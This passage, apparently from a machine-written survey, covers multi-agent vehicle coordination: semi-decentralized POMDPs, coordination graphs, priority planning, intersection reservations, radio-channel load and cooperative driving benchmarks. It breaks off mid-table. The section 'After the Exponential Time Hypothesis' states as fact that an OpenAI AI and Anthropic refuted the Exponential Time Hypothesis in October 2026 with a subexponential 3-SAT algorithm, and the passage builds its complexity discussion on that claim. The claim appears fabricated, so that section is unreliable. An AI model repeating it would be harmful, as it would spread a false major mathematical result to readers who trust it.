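A lost message can break a quasi-classical structure at any moment. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models links that can fail with a semi-decentralized POMDP, or SDec-POMDP. It extends the Dec-POMDP with a probability distribution over how long each agent must wait before it can communicate again. This distribution may depend on the state and the agents' actions. Vehicle A might lose its link behind a lorry, and a good policy could move it to where the link returns.

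Connected agents share a memory called a blackboard. An agent that regains its link adds its stored history to the blackboard and receives what the others have added. Connected agents follow a joint policy based on the blackboard, while each disconnected agent follows its own policy based on what it has stored. The Dec-POMDP is the special case in which the links never work, so the new model is at least as hard, and Al-Husseini and colleagues conclude that it is NEXP-complete. They also prove that it is equivalent to the MPOMDP, but their conversion puts whole histories into single observations. This makes the problem exponentially larger, so the lower complexity of the MPOMDP doesn't carry over.

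The exact algorithm, RS-SDA*, searches through partly completed policies. It adds an action for one history at a time and always continues with the policy that has the highest estimated reward. The estimate may be too high but never too low, so the search can't discard the best policy. It saves work by merging histories that lead to the same belief or are otherwise interchangeable. In the parts of a policy where the agents are connected, it computes values directly from their shared belief.

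Al-Husseini and colleagues ran RS-SDA* on versions of standard two-agent problems and on a new one in which an aircraft and a ship evacuate a patient. The table shows the best expected reward, with the computing time in brackets. For the column without links, they used an older algorithm that RS-SDA* builds on.

| Problem and number of steps | When the agents can communicate | Never connected | Sometimes connected | Always connected |
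|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 10 | 75 per cent of the time when both listen | 15.2 (271 s) | 34.7 (under 1 s) | 60.5 (under 1 s) |
| Firefighting, 5 | at the same house | −7.07 (29 s) | −7.07 (49 s) | −6.98 (37 s) |
| Box pushing, 4 | both in a marked area | 98.6 (18 s) | 99.6 (under 1 s) | 99.6 (under 1 s) |
| Mars, 6 | near the same unfinished drill site | 18.6 (4 s) | 20.1 (2 s) | 20.1 (3 s) |
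| Mars, 6 | near the same unfinished survey site | 18.6 (4 s) | 18.6 (143 s) | 20.1 (3 s) |
| Evacuation, 7 | one has arrived at the patient or hospital, the other is next to it | 3.27 (2 s) | 6.36 (33 s) | 6.62 (1 s) |

Where a link works can matter more than how often it works. In the Mars problem, links near drill sites provide almost all the benefit of full sharing, because drilling takes both agents. With six steps, links near survey sites, where one agent is enough, provide none of that benefit. For traffic, this suggests that reliable coverage at junctions is more useful than the same amount of coverage on empty roads.

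Occasional links made planning much faster in Dec-Tiger, but in the survey-site version of Mars and in the evacuation problem they made it slower than with constant links or no links. With eight steps, the evacuation problem exceeded the 16-gigabyte memory limit. Partial sharing can be harder to plan for than no sharing because the planner has to prepare for both connected and disconnected agents.

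### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi gave the single-agent algorithm on which Liu and Zhang's method builds. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can solve the single-agent problem in polynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis states that solving 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula of a certain type, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

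OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives a subexponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT. The lower bound still shows that a much faster planner would lead to a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, but this is no longer a reason to think such a planner impossible, because 3-SAT has an algorithm faster than the hypothesis allowed. The refutation doesn't provide such a planner, so whether observable POMDPs have a polynomial-time algorithm remains open.

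A weaker version of the bound might still hold. Proofs of this kind typically encode a formula with $v$ variables as a problem of size about $2^{\sqrt{v}}$. A polynomial-time planner would then solve 3-SAT in time $2^{O(\sqrt{v})}$, which is far faster than needed to refute the hypothesis. If 3-SAT can't be solved that fast, polynomial-time planning would still be impossible.

The other hardness results here don't depend on the hypothesis. Even if it is false, Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for the NP-hard problems would prove that P equals NP. The quasi-polynomial algorithms don't depend on the hypothesis either.

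### Worst cases and ordinary traffic

A hardness theorem shows that some instances of a problem are difficult, but those instances may be nothing like driving. In the tiling problem, two agents need compatible answers for a million cells, and any of those answers may matter. At the junction, A mainly needs to know about a few metres of kerb during the next few seconds.

Old observations also matter less in traffic because the scene keeps changing. With the rates assumed earlier for pedestrians coming and going, a detection raises A's belief 0.57 above its long-run level of 0.1. The difference shrinks by 30 per cent a second and is below 0.02 after ten seconds. A short memory may therefore be enough even if $\gamma$ is too small for the theorem to help.

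Many different histories also lead to the same action. Under penalties of 1 and 10,000, A should brake whether its belief is 0.01 or 0.67, so a planner can treat the two beliefs alike. Traffic rules remove much of the remaining difficulty. If B has to give way to A, the vehicles don't need to search for the best joint policy each time they meet, though the rule may cause some unnecessary waiting.

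These features make it plausible that most encounters are easy, although a theorem about worst cases can't show how many are. Rules help least in unusual situations, such as when a crashed lorry blocks two lanes and drivers have to improvise. The benchmarks don't settle the question either, because the semi-decentralized problems have at most 512 states. Three vehicles, each with 20 possible positions and 5 possible speeds, have a million joint states even without pedestrians.

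## How the cost grows with the number of vehicles

Suppose all vehicles share everything at once, so one planner has every observation. It still has to choose an action for each vehicle, and every additional vehicle multiplies the number of possible combinations, or joint actions. If each vehicle has five possible manoeuvres, two vehicles have $5^2 = 25$ joint actions, ten have 9,765,625 and twenty have about $10^{14}$. To make a single decision without looking ahead, a computer that checks a billion joint actions a second would take about a hundredth of a second for ten vehicles and 26 hours for twenty.

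The number of joint observations grows in the same way. If each vehicle can make ten different observations, twenty vehicles have $10^{20}$ joint observations. The number of states grows this way too, so even a fully observed problem, which takes time polynomial in the number of states and joint actions, takes exponentially longer to solve as vehicles are added.

Sharing can lower the worst-case difficulty from NEXP to PSPACE for a fixed number of vehicles, but it does not prevent the rapid growth in difficulty as vehicles are added. Scheffe, Kahle and Alrifaee (2025) point out in *Simultaneous Computation with Multiple Prioritizations in Multi-Agent Motion Planning* that finding the best set of collision-free paths for many agents on a grid is NP-hard. This is true even though the planner knows every agent's position and destination. Premise 4 therefore fails in the formal sense as the number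 of vehicles grows, unless P equals NP. It could still hold in practice if ordinary traffic has a structure that makes planning easier.

### Planning with neighbours only

Two cars at opposite ends of a town rarely affect each other in the next few seconds. If each vehicle has five possible actions and coordinates only with its six nearest neighbours, it has at most $5^7 = 78{,}125$ joint actions to consider, however many other vehicles there are. The total across all vehicles then grows linearly with the number of vehicles.

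| Vehicles | Joint actions of all vehicles | Total over groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 781,250 |
| 20 | about 10¹⁴ | 1,562,500 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 7,812,500 |

But the groups overlap and may reach different conclusions. A's group may include B but not car D, which is in B's group. A then calculates that B should wait, while B takes D into account and calculates that it should turn instead.

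A *coordination graph*, which Carlos Guestrin, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr introduced in 2001, avoids such conflicts. It links two vehicles if their actions jointly affect some part of the reward, and the team's reward is the sum of these parts. For example, twenty cars in a single lane might each have five possible manoeuvres and be linked to the car ahead. The last car finds its best manoeuvre for each of the five that the car ahead could choose, which takes 25 checks, and passes the five resulting values forward. The next car adds these values to its own part of the reward and does the same. After about 480 checks, the cars have found the best of the $10^{14}$ joint actions.

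The saving depends on which cars are linked. If the twenty cars fill four lanes and each is linked to the cars beside, ahead and behind, the calculation covers up to five vehicles at a time, which takes at most 3,125 checks per vehicle, or 62,500 in all. But if the twenty cars meet at a junction where any two might collide, the calculation has to find the first car's best action for every combination of the other nineteen cars' actions, which again takes $5^{20}$ checks.

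These figures are for one decision. Over several steps, B's action affects C, and C's reaction affects a car that B has no link to. Planning with neighbours works over longer periods only if these effects fade as they pass from car to car.

### How quickly influence fades

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, give a condition under which an agent can ignore distant agents. Their agents sit on a fixed graph. Each one's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total future reward agent $i$ can expect if the joint state is $s$ and the joint action is $a$. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\beta^t$ times its value, for some discount factor $\beta$ below 1. The *exponential-decay property* holds if, for constants $c$ and $\rho < 1$,

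$$|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s',a')| \le c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}$$

whenever $(s,a)$ and $(s',a')$ differ only for agents more than $\kappa$ links away from $i$.

When agents act on local information, an effect travels one link per step, so a change $\kappa + 1$ links away takes $\kappa + 1$ steps to arrive, and the discount has reduced its weight by then. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, the property therefore holds with $\rho = \beta$ and $c = \bar r/(1-\beta)$. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves this for agents that act on their own states and those of their neighbours, information that a short-range radio could provide.

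The general guarantee is weak for driving. With two decisions a second, $\beta = 0.95$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, the total reward is at most 20. Keeping the error below 1 per cent of that requires $\kappa = 89$, so A must consider cars up to 89 links away. Qu and colleagues prove a stronger bound if each agent's state quickly stops depending on its starting state. If this dependence is multiplied by $\mu$ at each step, then $\rho = \beta\mu$. For the same accuracy, 13 links are enough if $\mu = 0.8$, and three if $\mu = 0.5$ (taking the remaining constant in the bound as 1).

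Three links cover seven vehicles in a single lane, but 25 in a grid of traffic where each car has four neighbours, which gives about $3 \times 10^{17}$ joint actions. The algorithm stores a value for every combination of states and actions in the neighbourhood. If each vehicle has 100 possible states, even seven vehicles have about $8 \times 10^{18}$ state-action combinations. The computation and storage needed for each vehicle may therefore be far too large, even if the total grows only linearly with the number of vehicles. A neural network can replace the table of values, but the guarantee doesn't cover the error this adds.

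In Qu and colleagues' traffic example, the agents are road links and their actions are traffic signals. This fits the model's fixed graph because roads keep the same neighbours, whereas cars change theirs every few seconds. The model also assumes that agents observe their own states exactly, so it cannot represent a pedestrian hidden from every vehicle. The algorithm finds a policy that small adjustments can barely improve, but this policy may be worse than the best one.

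A distant vehicle can have a large effect through a chain reaction. Suppose each driver in a column brakes 10 per cent harder than the one ahead. If the first car slows gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the car twenty places behind brakes at 6.7, close to an emergency stop. If each driver instead brakes 10 per cent more gently than the one ahead, that car slows at 0.12. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive around a circular track 230 metres long, and a stop-and-go wave formed even though nothing blocked the road.

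The discount gives such effects less weight but does not remove them. With $\beta = 0.95$, a collision ten seconds from now counts for 36 per cent of one that happens immediately. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) drops the discount but needs an extra condition to ensure that a disturbance fades with distance. Columns of cars that amplify each other's braking are unlikely to meet that condition. More recent methods, such as the one in *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), still build on exponential decay.

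### Asking only where paths cross

Sparse interactions also reduce how much vehicles need to communicate. *QueryPOMDP*, by Melo, Spaan and Witwicki, studies two robots that start on opposite sides of a wall and must pass through the same narrow doorway. Each knows its own position and can ask for the other's. A robot asked everywhere along its route when there was no penalty for asking, but only near the doorway when each question carried a penalty of 0.3.

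To plan this, Melo and colleagues first compute the best joint policy as if both robots could see everything. Each robot then assumes that the other follows that policy and solves its own POMDP, in which asking is one of the actions. This avoids an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs, but the assumption is slightly wrong because the other robot can't see everything either.

The method was tested on eight maps. The reward was 10 for reaching the goal, with penalties of 20 for meeting in a narrow place and 0.1 for each question. Questions succeeded 80 per cent of the time in marked areas and never elsewhere. The table gives average total rewards for five of the maps, with later rewards counting for less.

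| Map | Joint states | Ask when worthwhile | Never ask | Ask at every step | Free, complete information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 441 | 5.13 | −1.83 | 1.96 | 5.79 |
| Map 2 | 1,296 | 3.60 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| Pentagon | 2,704 | 6.44 | 5.64 | 5.04 | 7.61 |
| CIT | 4,900 | 5.26 | 5.31 | 3.29 | 5.31 |
| SUNY | 5,476 | 5.33 | 5.28 | 3.30 | 5.30 |

On the small maps, the robots often got in each other's way, and they gained much of the benefit of complete information by asking well-chosen questions. On CIT and SUNY, they met so rarely that robots that never asked did just as well. Robots that asked at every step scored about 2 points lower there, almost exactly the total penalty for their questions ($0.1/(1-0.95) = 2$).

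The method reduces the number of messages, but the planner still has to handle every robot's position. Each robot can occupy 21 positions on Map 1, so two robots have 441 joint states and ten would have about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$. In *Exploiting Sparse Interactions for Optimizing Communication in Dec-MDPs*, an earlier workshop paper from 2012, Melo and colleagues say the approach can be used with any number of agents, but they tested it only with two.

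### How large neighbourhoods get

The size of a neighbourhood depends on how crowded the space is. In *Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis*, Mai, Liwang and colleagues (2025) simulated between 3 and 15 small drones in a space of 30 by 30 by 10 metres. Each drone considered only those within a set distance, chosen so that no drone farther away could cause a collision within the next step. The average number of neighbours rose from 0.67 with three drones to 5.51 with fifteen. Linking every drone to every other would have taken 2.1 to 3.0 times as many links.

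The figures reported by Mai and colleagues don't support their description of the growth as sublinear. The number of drones rose fivefold, while the average number of neighbours rose eightfold. At every size, a drone's neighbours made up between 34 and 48 per cent of the other drones, with no downward trend. In a fixed space, considering only neighbours therefore saved a roughly constant share of the work but didn't slow its growth. The total work would grow linearly only if more vehicles were spread over more road at the same density, so that each vehicle had the same number of neighbours as before.

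If the drones chose jointly among five manoeuvres, a group of average size would have about 15 joint actions in the smallest test and about 35,000 in the largest. The planner avoids searching these combinations by letting one drone at a time revise its path while the others keep theirs. A drone changes its path only if doing so lowers its own cost by at least a set amount $\varepsilon$. Because the penalty for coming too close is the same for both drones in a pair, every change also lowers a function shared by the whole group by at least $\varepsilon$, so the process must stop. The result is an approximate equilibrium, and a different order of revisions could lead to a better or worse one.

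The same planner ran on three and then four small wheeled vehicles at a model intersection, and each step took less than 0.2 seconds. Mai and colleagues don't report how this time changes with the number of vehicles. Fewer links should make each calculation faster, but the number of revisions before the process stops may grow.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs*, instead limit the neighbourhood so that each vehicle considers at most the six others that matter most to its decision. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle chooses one of nine actions, which combine three lane choices with three speed choices. Ten vehicles have about 3.5 billion joint actions, but on the road each vehicle uses a trained policy to choose from only its own nine.

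The cap keeps computation constant on the road but not in training, where a central unit has the global state and there are still $9^n$ joint actions. To reduce the search, Han and colleagues give the same code to situations in which the vehicles stand in similar relations to each other, even if their exact positions differ. They tested this on 28,743 interactions between pairs of vehicles. In over 92 per cent of comparisons between situations with the same code, the best policies differed by less than 0.3, a fairly loose threshold on a measure whose maximum is 0.69 or 1, depending on the base of the logarithm. A cap of six is also most likely to leave out a relevant vehicle at a crowded junction, where coordination matters most.

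### Planning one vehicle at a time

Vehicles can also avoid joint actions by planning in order of priority. The first vehicle plans its path and sends it to the others, the second plans around that path, and so on. Each vehicle solves only its own problem, so the work grows linearly with the number of vehicles. But the result depends on the order, and twenty vehicles have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders.

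Many of these priority orders are equivalent, because priority matters only between vehicles that could collide. In a line of twenty cars, where each could hit only the one ahead or behind, there are 19 such pairs, so $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ orders differ in effect.

Scheffe and colleagues compared ways to choose the order in which vehicles plan, using a simulated road network with an intersection, a motorway and slip roads. The vehicles replanned every 0.2 seconds for seven seconds, in 50 random variations for each number of vehicles. In a plain system, most vehicles wait while others plan, and Scheffe and colleagues use this time to try several orders at once and keep the best. The table shows how often the vehicles avoided a deadlock, in which they block each other and can't continue.

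| Vehicles | Possible orders | No deadlock, fixed order | No deadlock, several orders tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 94% | 100% |
| 15 | about 1.3 × 10¹² | 82% | 98% |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 54% | 86% |

With five and ten vehicles, trying several priority orders gave a plan whose cost was within 1 per cent of the best order's. With fifteen and twenty, the search for the best order didn't finish in a reasonable time. Even the best order can be worse than the best joint plan, because higher-priority vehicles never make room for lower-priority ones.

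Computing time was less of a problem. One vehicle takes about 18 milliseconds to plan, and with a fixed order the twenty vehicles needed up to 11 sequential stages. Eleven stages should take 198 of the 200 milliseconds available, but the longest measured time was 69 milliseconds, partly because vehicles blocked by others had few options to search. In a laboratory test with ten model vehicles and at most two stages, planning took a median of 72 milliseconds and a maximum of 111.

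The number of planning stages grows roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles, according to *Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees* (Xu, Scheffe and Alrifaee, 2024). The paper's method limits the number of stages by splitting the vehicles into groups that plan at the same time. A vehicle doesn't yet have the plans of higher-priority vehicles in other groups, so it stays out of every place they could reach. This is safe but wastes space, since a car that will turn left also blocks the space it would need to turn right. With twenty vehicles, raising the limit from one stage to four increased the median speed by 10 per cent, and allowing more stages, up to the eleven that planning strictly in order could require, brought no further improvement.

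Machine learning can also shorten each stage. *Accelerating Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) trains a neural network on solved examples and uses its output as a starting point for the exact calculation.

Premise 4 therefore holds in the practical sense for about twenty vehicles, one decision at a time, if a safe plan is good enough and occasional deadlocks are acceptable. These experiments don't measure how much sharing contributes, because every vehicle in them was automated and shared its plans. The earlier benchmarks do compare results with and without communication links, but only for two agents.

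### Reserving space at an intersection

Intersection reservations are the simplest form of planning in order. Dresner and Stone (2008) propose them as a replacement for traffic lights in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*. Dresner (2008) explains in *Extended Thesis Abstract for Doctoral Mentoring Program* that the intersection is divided into a grid of tiles, and an approaching vehicle "calls ahead" to the computer that manages the intersection. The vehicle requests the tiles along its path for the times when it will be on them. Under the rule "first come, first served", the computer grants the request if no earlier reservation conflicts with it. Otherwise, the computer rejects the request, and the vehicle slows down and tries again.

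Suppose a car covers eight tiles at a time and takes three seconds to cross. If the manager divides time into tenths of a second, it checks $8 \times 30 = 240$ entries per request. Twenty requests take 4,800 checks, compared with $10^{14}$ joint actions. The number of checks stays this low because the manager never reconsiders a reservation it has granted.

It also gives up the best joint schedule. Suppose one car wants to cross a main road while two others approach on it from opposite directions. The crossing car conflicts with both, but they don't conflict with each other, and each car needs the intersection for two seconds. If the crossing car requests the intersection first, the other two wait two seconds each, or four in total. If it waited for them instead, the total would be two seconds. With ten cars on the main road that could all pass side by side, the total would be twenty seconds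 if the crossing car went first and two if it waited.

Dresner and Stone report that reservations could far outperform traffic lights and stop signs in simulation. But in 2016 Michael Levin, Stephen Boyles and Rahul Patel constructed cases in which traffic lights cause less delay, for example because reservations let cars from side streets repeatedly interrupt a busy main road. The manager can also imitate a traffic light, so it could do so when a light would work better.

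*Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes that vehicles coordinate directly with each other at intersections where the infrastructure for a manager is too expensive.

A reservation contains the vehicle's intended path but not its beliefs. The manager can prevent A and B from reserving the same tile, but it has no information about the pedestrian behind the van unless a vehicle or roadside camera reports them. Reservations make choosing joint actions manageable by leaving out the uncertainty that made sharing beliefs useful.

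### The load on the radio channel

Adding vehicles also adds messages to the same channel. At 6 Mbit/s, a common setting for safety messages, a 300-byte position message takes 0.4 milliseconds to send, or about 0.5 with the gaps between messages. A vehicle that sends ten of these a second occupies 0.5 per cent of the channel's time, so 200 vehicles within range of each other would fill it. On a six-lane road with a car every 20 metres in each lane, about 180 vehicles are within 300 metres of A. Their position messages alone would take up 90 per cent of the channel.

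Messages start to collide well before the channel is full. If 180 vehicles each picked one of 200 time slots at random, 59 per cent of messages would overlap with at least one other. Real radios do much better because they listen before they send or choose slots that seem to be free. Neither method helps when a building between B and C blocks their signals to each other but A receives both. B and C may then transmit at the same moment, and A can decode neither message. This is most likely at corners with buildings, which is also where A most needs reports from other vehicles.

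Vehicles can reduce the load by sending messages less often. Under the American standard SAE J2945/1, a vehicle with up to 25 others within 100 metres sends its position every 100 milliseconds. Above 25 vehicles, the interval grows in proportion to their number, up to 600 milliseconds. With 75 vehicles nearby, the interval is 300 milliseconds, so the total stays at about 250 messages a second, but each vehicle's information is up to three times as old. This does little harm in a traffic jam, where a car at 10 km/h moves only 0.8 metres between messages, but it matters more if fast traffic passes next to the jam.

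The total data in object lists grows faster than in position messages, because a crowded road has more senders and each has more objects to report. If 50 vehicles each report 20 objects ten times a second, at 40 bytes an object, the lists take up 3.2 Mbit/s before signatures, more than half of the channel. A then receives 10,000 object reports a second, mostly about the same few dozen cars, and has to match each one to an object it already tracks. This matching is manageable, but merging features takes much more computation. If A's network needed 5 milliseconds to align and merge the features from one sender, twenty senders would use up the whole tenth of a second between updates.

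Even wired links can cause delays when vehicles coordinate closely. Scheffe and colleagues connected 20 computers by Ethernet, one for each simulated vehicle. With a single planning order, communication took a median of 4 milliseconds and a maximum of 33. When the vehicles tried several orders at once, the median rose to 11 milliseconds and the maximum to 157, which is most of the 200-millisecond time step. They attribute this partly to software they hadn't designed for efficient communication. Their main comparison leaves out communication time and lost messages, so vehicles communicating by radio might not match the planning times they report.

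A second report about the same kerb adds much less than the first, so on a crowded street one or two well-placed vehicles could report the pedestrian while the rest leave the channel free. Giving such reports priority over routine position messages would use little capacity, because most vehicles have no pedestrian to report most of the time.

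## Whether sharing improves driving in tests

A shared report improves driving only if it changes what a vehicle does. Researchers test this in *closed-loop* simulations, in which the vehicle's actions affect what happens next, so a vehicle that brakes too late collides. An *open-loop* test instead compares a planned path with a recorded drive, so a bad plan doesn't change what happens next. Most of the closed-loop studies below use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

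### CALL: sharing compressed views and plans

*Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Gao and Zhang, 2025) describes a system called CALL. Each vehicle has a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change and what reward the vehicle will receive. The network's input is a small bird's-eye-view image of the road, the nearby vehicles and their planned paths.

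The network compresses this image into a *latent state*, which consists of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values. Another 2,048 numbers carry information from earlier steps. The vehicle's *latent intention* is its planned path, stored as a list of waypoints, each about 14 bits. Together these take up roughly 8 kilobytes, nearly all of it for the 2,048 numbers. A receiver with the same network can decode them into an image and add the sender's view to its own.

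To work out what is worth sending, Wang and colleagues split the error of a prediction $k$ steps ahead into two parts:

$$z_{t+k} - \hat z_{t+k} = (z_{t+k} - \bar z_{t+k}) + (\bar z_{t+k} - \hat z_{t+k})$$

Here $z$ is the true latent state, $\hat z$ the prediction from the vehicle's own information, and $\bar z$ the prediction the network would make if it also had the shared information. The first bracket is the model's own error, which sharing can't remove. The second is the error due to missing information. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total is at most

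$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} N_1^{\,j}\left(\sqrt{\Psi} + \frac{N_2\,\mathcal{E}_x + 2jB_x\,\mathcal{E}_P}{\delta}\right)$$

$\Psi$ reflects the error left after training. $\mathcal{E}_x$ measures how far the vehicle's latent state is from the one it would have with shared information, and $\mathcal{E}_P$ measures how badly the model predicts changes in the scene, including changes in other vehicles' behaviour. The remaining symbols are constants. Receiving other vehicles' latent states reduces $\mathcal{E}_x$ and receiving their intentions reduces $\mathcal{E}_P$, so CALL sends both. If $N_1$ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with $k$, which makes it more useful for identifying sources of error than for predicting how large the error will be.

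The measured accuracy gives a rough idea of how much each part contributes:

| Steps ahead | Accuracy without sharing | Accuracy with CALL | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 87% | 48% |
| 30 | 63% | 80% | 46% |
| 60 | 58% | 72% | 33% |

Sharing removed almost half of the errors up to 30 steps ahead and a third at 60 steps (six seconds, if there are ten steps a second). The remaining errors came from the model itself or from information the vehicles didn't share. Private information is therefore a large part of the difficulty here, as premise 1 requires, but a smaller part as the vehicle looks further ahead.

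A second result shows that if the prediction error is small enough, the vehicle's expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of what it could achieve with all the information in the system. The more sharply the reward changes with the state, the smaller the error must be. The guarantee is therefore weakest in situations such as passing a pedestrian, where half a metre can be the difference between passing smoothly and colliding.

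### How a CALL vehicle chooses its partners

A vehicle using CALL chooses its communication partners by distance. It compares its recent predictions with what it then observed. If the error exceeds a threshold $c$, it extends its communication range by 5 metres and requests the latent states and intentions of the vehicles within that range. Otherwise the range stays the same. In the training runs, the vehicle reconsidered its range only once every 2,000 steps.

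This rule reacts to past mistakes. At the junction with the van, A correctly predicts an empty road until the pedestrian steps out, so no error prompts A to ask B. A receives B's view only if B is already within range. The earlier calculation of a report's value would have led A to ask, because it accounts for what A can't see.

### What CALL did in traffic

Wang and colleagues tested CALL in CARLA with 150 vehicles and then with 250 (the main text gives 230). The trained vehicle had to cover about 150 metres of a four-lane road, choosing at each step from 15 combinations of acceleration and steering. It earned about twice the reward of a vehicle with a similar world model but no messages. Sharing latent states without the waypoints earned only about half of CALL's reward.

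In a test of 15,000 steps, they compared three levels of information:

| Information available | Waypoints reached | Steps spent in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Own view and others' latent states | 52% | 0.63% |
| The same plus others' intentions (CALL) | 87% | 0.28% |
| Full observation | 80% | 0.59% |

CALL also learned faster than the vehicle with full observation, reaching the same reward after 120,000 training steps instead of 180,000. Wang and colleagues suspect that irrelevant observations slow down learning. The agents in the grid problem discussed earlier also did worse with complete sharing than with less. CALL performed well for any threshold $c$ between 10 and 80.

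The table has no row for a vehicle without messages, so it doesn't show how many collisions sharing prevented. The images also came from the simulator's own records of where everything was, so they lack the detection and position errors that real vehicles would share. Because each vehicle maximizes only its own reward, CALL doesn't address the joint planning problem in premise 3. Its results mainly support premise 2, since a few kilobytes from each nearby vehicle were enough to improve decisions.

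CALL needs about 0.11 megabytes per step. The alternative needs 5 megabytes, and Wang and colleagues describe it in one place as raw inputs and in another as sharing with all 230 vehicles. At ten steps a second, CALL needs about 8.5 Mbit/s, which is still more than the 6 Mbit/s at which vehicles commonly send safety messages. The 6 Mbit/s rate leaves room for about nine CALL senders within radio range of each other.

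### Reports about a hidden pedestrian

Many cooperative systems feed shared data into the planner and train it to imitate an expert driver. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, keep the shared data out of the planner. The planner uses the vehicle's own cameras to propose several trajectories and a favourite. A separate network combines detections from the vehicle, other vehicles and roadside units. For each object $i$ it estimates the probability $e_i$ that the object exists and the probability $w_{im}$ of each possible future $m$. The probability that trajectory $c$ is safe is then

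$$P_c = \prod_i \left[(1-e_i) + e_i \sum_m w_{im}\, s_c(i,m)\right]$$

where $s_c(i,m)$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids the object in that future and 0 if not. The vehicle takes the trajectory closest to the planner's favourite among those that are safe enough.

Suppose a roadside unit reports a person standing behind the van. The network estimates a 0.67 probability that the person exists, and the person steps in front of A in half of the predicted futures. The probability that A can safely drive on is then $0.33 + 0.67 \times 0.5$, or about 0.67. If the system requires a probability of at least 0.8, A switches to a slower trajectory on the same path.

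The limit Li and colleagues chose corresponds to an observed collision risk of about 0.2 for a vehicle that never changes its trajectory. The system checks again at every step, so the real risk should be much lower. But under the earlier penalties of 1 and 10,000, A should brake at a risk of 0.0001. A limit near 0.2 relies heavily on the vehicle having time to brake later.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 85 routes in V2Xverse, a cooperative-driving platform built on CARLA. The *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for collisions and other infractions. The planner alone scored 57.6. Adding the safety check with only the vehicle's own detections raised this to 62.9, and adding roadside detections raised it to 70.7. Sharing accounts for 7.8 of the 13.1 points gained, and the safety check without sharing accounts for the other 5.3.

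They also removed all pedestrians from the vehicle's own sensor data in 72 scenarios. CoSel's collisions rose only from 17 to 19, because the shared detections replaced the missing ones. Collisions for CoDriving, an older system, rose from 19 to 32 even though it also receives shared data. The planner alone collided in 50 scenarios.

CoDriving's training data are a likely reason for its failure. In the V2Xverse recordings, the expert braked for 7,158 identifiable causes. The vehicle's own sensors could detect 97.7 per cent of them, and none was an object ahead that only the roadside unit could detect. A planner that imitates these recordings has almost no examples of braking for something its own sensors can't detect. *CoVLM-Bench* (2026) cites a related finding from the closed-loop benchmark MDrive that better cooperative perception doesn't necessarily improve planning. Premise 2 therefore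 requires a planner that can use shared reports as well as a channel that delivers them.

### Vehicles that talk in words

*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lets vehicles send each other short messages in English. A large language model (LLM) controls each vehicle. Every half second, it chooses a manoeuvre and writes a message that the others receive at the next step. After a failed run, the models discuss what went wrong and agree on a strategy for the next one. In three of the six scenarios, another vehicle can see something the driver can't. In the other three, the vehicles have to settle conflicting plans.

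The table gives the percentage of vehicles that collided. The second column shows the best of three methods without messages.

| Scenario | Silent, best method | Talking, untrained | Talking, after joint discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking with a blocked view | 62.0 | 91.1 | 1.1 |
| Red light | 93.3 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Left turn | 64.4 | 85.6 | 6.7 |
| Overtaking by agreement | 32.8 | 87.8 | 3.3 |
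| Merging onto a highway | 15.0 | 67.2 | 6.7 |
| Leaving a highway | 32.8 | 53.3 | 18.3 |

Cui and colleagues built these scenarios to be accident-prone, so the collision rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. They also tested joint discussion only in vehicles that exchanged messages, so part of the improvement may come from the discussion rather than the messages. It is fairer to compare vehicles that each learned by reflecting on their own mistakes. With messages, their collision rate fell from 76.7 to 51.1 per cent in the left turn, but rose from 32.8 to 53.9 per cent when leaving the highway.

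The messages used less than 300 bytes per step, about as much as a position broadcast. Computing time was a bigger problem, because the original model needed about 10 seconds for each half-second decision. A smaller model trained to copy its choices took between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds and had few collisions in any scenario, though it was sometimes too cautious when overtaking. After training, the vehicles used short signals such as "hold" and "go", because the models had trouble interpreting each other's longer messages.

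### Negotiating who goes first

Vehicles that see each other clearly can still have conflicting plans. *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested an LLM-based negotiation system on 92 tasks in CARLA, each with two to eight vehicles whose routes cross, merge or change lanes. The vehicles take turns making proposals, and an evaluator scores the result for safety, efficiency and agreement. A task counts as a success only if all vehicles finish without an infraction.

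| Method | Driving score | Successful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, one vehicle at a time | 35.2 | 11% |
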